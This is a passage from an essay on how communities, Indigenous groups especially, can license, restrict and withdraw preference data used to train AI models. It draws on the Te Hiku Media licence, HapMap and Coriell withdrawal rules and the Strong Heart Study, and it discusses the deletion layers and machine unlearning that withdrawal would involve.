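The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media already uses licences of this kind for language data. It is a charity in the far north of New Zealand with ties to five iwi (tribes). It started as a radio station and now also builds speech technology for the Māori language. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *Paetukutuku Webinar Series* (2023) describes its staff as kaitiaki, or guardians, of the language data they hold, rather than its owners. Their licence is called the Kaitiakitanga License, after the Māori word for guardianship.

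People who record themselves in Rongo, Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, agree that the organisation may use the recordings to improve its services and models. In return, it promises to use them only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to revive the language. These terms restrict the purpose of a use more tightly than the technology. Like the Havasupai form, they leave a lot to interpretation, but an organisation tied to the speakers' own tribes interprets them.

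Outside developers face stricter terms. Kukutai (2024) reports that they must sign a legally binding agreement before using some of the tools through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The API licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. The licence for Kaituhi, a transcription tool, goes further, since Te Hiku Media treats any attempt to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models as a violation. Without that rule, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a rival system on the transcripts without using the original recordings. The chapel could address the same loophole, shown in the last row of the table, by forbidding users to train other models on its assistant's answers.

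A New Zealand government lab uses the licence by default for Māori cultural content, with permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. It embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that they don't get lost. A preference dataset could likewise include its terms in every file.

The licence binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't cover someone who gets a copy of the data elsewhere. A small charity would also have trouble proving what a foreign company had trained on. Te Hiku Media calls the licence "a work in progress", so it can revise the terms as new uses appear, but a developer needs to know which version it agreed to.

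Some Māori would rather control data by holding it themselves. At a summit in November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig said people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it there (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

### What restrictions cost

The bioethicists Caplan and Moreno drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Havasupai case. They suggest asking people to donate samples to science much as they donate organs, giving up all control afterwards. This would avoid most disputes about consent, at least where researchers can separate a sample from its donor's identity. The same approach could suit much preference data. For example, a churchgoer can donate ratings of recipes or tax advice for any use, provided the ratings don't include the chapel's name.

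A more serious objection is that controls can leave small groups worse off by keeping them out of shared data. Silcocks and colleagues found that 34% of the 9.9 million single-letter variants in the Indigenous Australian genomes they studied were absent from both of two widely used public collections. Doctors often suspect a variant because it is rare in the big databases, so they may misjudge one that is common on the Tiwi Islands but unrecorded. A clinical database listed an average of 104 variants as harmful or probably harmful for the study's population samples from Australia and Papua New Guinea, compared with 184 for European population samples. Silcocks and colleagues attribute the lower number to gaps in the database.

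AI developers could produce similar gaps. A company that has to satisfy a committee and renew its permission every two years to include 140 people may well leave them out. Its model would then answer the chapel's members according to other people's preferences. But the Australian evidence doesn't show that Indigenous control caused the gaps, which existed before the centre did. The study that began to fill them depended on careful consultation with the communities.

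Communities can make their data easier for developers to use without giving up control. Many could adopt the same licence, so that a developer's lawyers have to read it only once. They could also release harmless material openly and restrict the rest. A chapel, for example, could release its members' views on how long an email should be but restrict access to their views on funerals.

Restrictions also make it harder to check results. Sana and colleagues could test their citizens' panels because PRISM, the dataset they used, is public. If a developer says that a model reflects the views of 60 adults in one congregation and nobody else can see the answers, outsiders can't check the claim. The community's leaders might prefer this, because a church council that controls access could turn down a researcher who wants to know whether the women voted differently from the men.

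The custodian could let independent researchers run their analyses on its computers and take away only the results. It should be able to withhold restricted knowledge and details that identify individuals, but not findings that embarrass the leadership. If the custodian refuses access, a panel that excludes the leaders should hear appeals, and it should include members who were on the losing side of a vote.

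## Letting a community withdraw

Licences and renewal dates limit what others can do with a community's data while the community takes part. A community may also decide to leave altogether. The HapMap's planners let whole communities withdraw, but not individual donors.

The teams in Nigeria, Japan and China recorded each donor's population and sex but kept no link to a name. They also collected more samples than the project used, so that even the donors couldn't know whether their DNA was in the map. This protected people's privacy, but it also meant nobody could find and remove a particular person's sample.

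The donors could withdraw their samples only as a community. The Coriell Institute stores the samples under the NIGMS Human Genetic Cell Repository's *Policy for the Responsible Collection, Storage, and Research Use of Samples* (2004). Under this policy, a community advisory group can withdraw all of its community's samples if the group reflects "the views of a substantial portion of the community" and has considered the matter carefully. Coriell then destroys or returns the samples, whichever the community prefers. It can't recall samples that it has already sent to laboratories. The genetic data in the HapMap's public database couldn't be recalled either, because researchers around the world would already have copies.

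The policy doesn't define a "substantial portion", and the advisory group, usually six to eight people, makes its own rules for settling disagreements. Under another passage, collectors are to discuss a narrower right, to withdraw samples if researchers use them in ways that conflict with the original consent. A community that had simply changed its mind could withdraw its samples under the broader right but not under this one. If the advisory group dissolves, Coriell promises to go on respecting the community's recorded wishes, but the policy doesn't specify who could then ask for the samples back.

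No community appears to have used the rule, though a withdrawal might have attracted little attention. According to NHGRI, the US genome institute, the advisory groups were still receiving quarterly reports in 2010. The one in Ibadan still exists. The communities may be content, or they may have lost track of how researchers use their samples and so have little reason to ask for them back. One member of the Ibadan board told Ikhane and colleagues that people might ask whether they had been getting yearly information about their samples.

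Other communities did ask Coriell to stop. Coriell was selling genetic material from the Karitiana and Suruí peoples of Brazil for $85. *His genes for US $85* (Down To Earth, 2004) reports that the Brazilian government demanded an end to the sales and asked Interpol to intervene, while Coriell replied that the cells were only for research. *Blood taken from tribe in Brazil sold by scientists* (2007) reports that the two peoples and the Yanomami were still trying to stop the sales. Coriell answered that it had obtained the samples legally. Scientists had begun taking the Karitiana's blood in the 1970s, long before the 2004 policy. A community that wants a right to withdraw should get it in writing before anyone collects anything.

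### A tribe that left a study

The Strong Heart Study has followed heart disease in 13 American Indian tribes and communities since 1989. One community in Arizona withdrew its consent in 2016, which reduced the study from 4,549 participants to 3,516, according to *Low-moderate arsenic exposure and respiratory in American Indian communities* (Powers, Sanchez and colleagues, 2019).

The researchers then gave the remaining participants in Arizona more weight, so that the state again made up a third of the total. Arizona would originally have had about 1,500 participants, and about 470 were left, so each had to represent roughly three. This is reasonable if the tribe that left resembles its neighbours in how arsenic affects the lungs. A developer could do the same with preferences by giving more weight to similar chapels when one leaves. But it would then be estimating the views of people who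 had asked it to stop, so it should not present the estimates as their views.

It is also unclear how much the study deleted. Another of its papers, *The Relationship between Environmental Tobacco Smoke Exposure and Cardiovascular Disease*, left out 1,033 people because their tribe "withdrew its consent from publication".

The tribe stopped researchers from publishing with its data, which is different from having the data destroyed. A withdrawal agreement for preference data should state whether withdrawal means blocking publication or destroying the data.

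### What deletion means at each layer

A community's answers pass through several layers, and each is harder to clean than the one before.

| Layer | What deletion means | How to check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The developer erases the answers, the written reasons and the backups | Someone the community trusts inspects the storage | Low |
| Distributed copies | Every recipient erases its copy | Recipients confirm in writing, but could still keep a hidden copy | Low for each recipient |
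| Reward model | The developer trains a new one without the answers and destroys the old one | An auditor checks the list of training files | Moderate |
| Main model | The developer repeats the preference training with the new reward model | The same audit, plus tests of the model's answers | High |
| Models trained on its outputs | Their owners retrain or retire them | Outsiders usually can't | Falls on other companies, which may refuse |

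Even the first layer needs planning, because the developer can find the rows to delete only if each row has a code linking it to the rater's separately stored contact details. *Data Management in Health-Related Research Involving Indigenous Communities* examined nine agreements, policies and similar tools in detail, and only five dealt with withdrawal or disposal. One of the five required the research institution to confirm in writing that it had destroyed every copy.

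Copies held by others are a familiar limit on withdrawal in genomics. AWI-Gen, a study of heart and metabolic disease in Africa, lets participants leave at any time. *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa* explains that the biobanks then destroy the person's specimens and researchers generate no new data from them, but nobody can remove data already sent to an international archive. AI datasets also spread when people derive new datasets and models from them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of three face and person recognition datasets that found ethical problems in such derivatives.

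Developers usually add preference data to the main model late in training, which makes the data easier to withdraw than books or web pages. A developer that has saved the model from just before that stage can restart from there, though it still has to repeat the safety tests and any later training. It can reduce this work by handling withdrawals in batches. If 25 communities leave in a year, retraining every quarter means four rounds instead of 25.

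The last layer resembles the cell lines that scientists make from old blood samples. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research* points out that these lines can renew themselves indefinitely and are hard to withdraw once laboratories around the world have them. A model that another company trained on the chapel assistant's answers is similarly hard to withdraw.

### Exact retraining and approximate unlearning

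Machine unlearning can be exact or approximate. *Exact* unlearning produces a model that was never trained on the deleted data, usually by retraining without that data. *Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, which takes less computation but is harder to verify.

Developers can reduce the retraining that exact unlearning requires by dividing the data. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 raters at random into ten sets of 100, trains a reward model on each set and averages the ten scores. If one rater leaves, only one of the ten models needs retraining. But if group Y's 200 raters leave together, each set loses about 20 people and all ten models need retraining. If the developer had put Y's raters in two sets of their own, it could have deleted those two models without retraining the others.

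Separate community modules are also easier to delete, because the large model stays as it was. The developer should also check for traces elsewhere, such as in a classifier trained to recognise Y's members and send them to the right module, or in a later model trained on the module's answers.

*SIMU* (2025) describes two approximate methods that borrow from preference training. Negative preference optimization trains the model only on examples of what it should forget, and pushes the model away from them. The other rewards a replacement answer, such as "I don't know".

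Neither suits a community's preferences very well. "I don't know" may be a good reply to a question about a private address, but it doesn't help someone whose mother has just died. Pushing the model away from Y's choices could teach it to avoid prayers, which would misrepresent group X, where 30% of raters also prefer the answer with a prayer. The aim should be the model that the developer would have had without Y's data, and the only sure way to find out how that model would behave is to train one, at least on a small scale.

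Teaching a model a new answer doesn't necessarily remove what it learned before, and further training might bring the old behaviour back. A good test would compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the withdrawn community's data, then try to recover the deleted preferences from the adjusted model.

Much of the current research on unlearning has goals other than withdrawal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) compares ways of rewarding a model during unlearning, and *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) uses unlearning as a cheaper way to align a model. How well any method removes a whole community's preferences from a pooled model seems to be an open question. Until a developer has tested this on its own model, it shouldn't tell a community that approximate unlearning has erased the community's data.

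A community can run a simple check itself by counting how often the model adds a prayer to its answers to the bereaved user. With the training settings used earlier, the pooled model does so in about 4% of answers. After exact retraining without Y, it would do so about once in 4,800 answers. In 200 trials, Y's members could expect about eight prayers before the withdrawal and probably none after it. If the prayers continue at the old rate, the deletion has failed. If they stop, the developer may have retrained the model or just instructed the old one not to mention prayer.

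### The model after the community has left

When Y's 200 raters withdraw, support for answer A rises from 58% to 70%, because only X's raters are left. In genomics, a tribe that leaves a health study no longer appears in its new papers. The main difference here is that Y's members may keep using the model, and other people may keep asking it about them, even though its answers no longer take Y's views into account.

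How much Y loses by withdrawing depends on how much its votes influenced the model. In this example they had little influence. The pooled model already gave A about 96% of the time, so it matched the preferences of Y's members only 13% of the time. After the withdrawal, the match rate falls to 10%.

A community gives up the most by withdrawing when its votes decide the pooled result. Suppose X had been more evenly divided, with 55% for A. In the pooled data, A would get 440 votes from X and 20 from Y, or 46%, and B would win. The trained model would give B about 83% of the time and match Y's members 77% of the time. Without Y's raters, A would win with 55%, and the model would give B only 12% of the time and match Y's members 19% of the time.

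The developer's figures, meanwhile, may improve. If its model always gives A, agreement among the raters in its dataset rises from 58% to 70% when the people who disagreed most leave. Kyi and colleagues cite research on "data strikes", in which users withhold data together to gain power over technology companies. A small community has little such power on its own, since its departure makes the developer's figures look better. Several communities leaving together would be harder to ignore.

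Developers should therefore report who has left. Of the original 1,000 raters, 560 are known to prefer A, 240 are known to prefer B, and the views of the other 200 are no longer available. Support for A among the original raters could be from 56% to 76%. A developer that reports only "70%" assumes that the people who left were split in the same way as those who stayed.

### Remedies for the missing views

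The most direct remedy is for the model to stop imitating the community. If a user asks for an answer "as a member of Y", the model can decline and suggest something Y has published. This needs no data from Y except its name, and it can start on the day Y leaves. The restriction should cover only imitation, so that the model can still help a member with a funeral or answer a student's question about Y's history.

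A community could also leave its objections on record. One research code in the review of Indigenous data management gives any partner who disagrees with a paper the right to publish a dissenting opinion alongside it, but not to block it. Similarly, Y could withdraw its 200 sets of answers but leave a short statement, such as "Many of us want a prayer when someone has died. Ask before leaving it out." The developer would need separate permission to use this statement, and Y could withdraw it later. Y's members would write the statement for the public, so they could leave out anything they want to keep private.

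The statement could even serve Y's members better than the ratings did. X's raters outvoted Y's in the pooled data, but a model that follows the statement can ask bereaved users whether they would like a prayer. This would also help the 30% of X who prefer a prayer.

Some communities will want no statement and no special treatment, and a developer should accept that. The developer can still let individual users tell the assistant what they prefer.

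### Who can trigger a withdrawal

Coriell's rule relies on a small advisory group to judge what a substantial part of the community wants. A community that holds meetings can decide for itself whether to withdraw, but it has to choose how large a majority is required.

The invented chapel adopted its position on funeral prayers by a two-thirds majority, which meant 41 of the 61 members present. If withdrawal also required two-thirds, 21 members could keep the project going when 40 wanted to end it. If permission instead needed a new two-thirds majority whenever someone called a vote, 21 opponents could end a project that 40 members supported. Letting a simple majority, or 31 of 61, decide on withdrawal avoids both problems.

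Separating a pause from deletion also helps, because the developer can reverse a pause. Any ten members of the chapel can already call a meeting, and their request could also pause new training until the meeting, which would have to take place within 60 days. Limiting these pauses to one a year would keep a small faction from blocking the project permanently. If members vote at the meeting to leave, the developer could wait another month before deleting anything, in case members discover the vote was badly run.

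Restricted knowledge should be an exception. If a rater's answer describes part of a closed ceremony, the elders responsible for that ceremony should be able to have the answer removed immediately, without a vote.

Leaders alone should not be able to order the deletion of everything else. They might use that power to hide dissent, as they might use control over access. A secret ballot of all members makes this harder, as does a rule that the chapel keep its own record of past votes.

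The agreement should also name a successor in case the body that gave permission disappears. If a chapel closes, for example, its denomination could take over the right to withdraw. If a group never had a body to speak for it, as with "raters under 30", nobody can withdraw it as a whole, and its members can only leave one by one.

### Members who want to stay, and members who want to go

When a tribe left the Strong Heart Study, later papers excluded all of its members. *The association of mannose binding lectin genotype and immune response* likewise excluded everyone from a tribe that had declined to continue. Excluding everyone is simple and respects the tribe's authority, but some members may have wanted their data to help heart disease research.

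As with the Navajo engineer, a member's preference data can stay in the pool without the community's name. The developer should ask each member again whether to keep their answers, and remove the answers of anyone who doesn't reply. It should also delete answers on the subjects that led to the withdrawal if those answers would still identify the community.

The people who stay can't represent the ones who left. In the burial example, if the 54 objectors leave and the other six people stay, the remaining answers show unanimous support for describing the customs. The developer should delete those six answers too.

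Conversely, a member may want to leave while the community stays. One genetics project in the review gave people 60 days after collection to withdraw their samples, in case others had pressured them into taking part. The Alaska Area Specimen Bank lets people have their samples destroyed at any time. Allowing withdrawal at any time suits preference data better, since deleting a few rows takes almost no effort. Requests should go to someone outside the community's leadership, so that leaving doesn't become a public act of disloyalty.

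*From biocolonialism to emancipation*, a framework for research with Indigenous Australians, recommends finding out in advance whether wishes about the disposal and return of samples should be recorded in individual consent or in a community agreement. For preference data, such wishes should be recorded in both, with a written rule for when the two conflict.

### Promises a collector can keep

*The evolution of withdrawal* reports that international guidelines from 2009 on epidemiological research require researchers to stop collecting new data about anyone who withdraws. Researchers may decide whether to remove stored samples and data, but if they don't intend to, they must make this clear at the outset.

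A developer of AI models can promise more than that:

1. It will stop collecting answers and start no new training with them as soon as the community asks for a pause.
2. It will stop the model from speaking in the community's name within a week of a vote to leave.
3. It will delete the raw answers and backups by a fixed date and confirm this in writing.
4. It will ask every known recipient to delete its copy, and tell the community which ones have confirmed.
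5. It will retrain the reward model without the answers and destroy the old one.
6. It will leave the answers out of its next main model and retire the current one by a fixed date.

An AI company can't promise that other companies will remove what their models learned, or that the new model will serve the community as well as the old one did. If it has published the main model's weights, it also can't promise to retire that model, because other people will have copies.

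*Partnering with First Nations in Northern British Columbia Canada* describes a planned biobank that treats samples as "on loan", to be returned on request. A developer can honestly describe a community's raw answers as on loan too. Saying the same of a trained model would be misleading, because the developer can retire or replace the model but can't return it to the community as a set of answers.

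The last two promises are the most expensive to keep, so a developer will be most tempted to break them. Before collection starts, the contract should require the developer to keep the saved version of the model it would need for retraining and to set aside money for the work. The contract should also state what happens if the developer misses the deadline, for example that it must take the old model out of service until the new one is ready.
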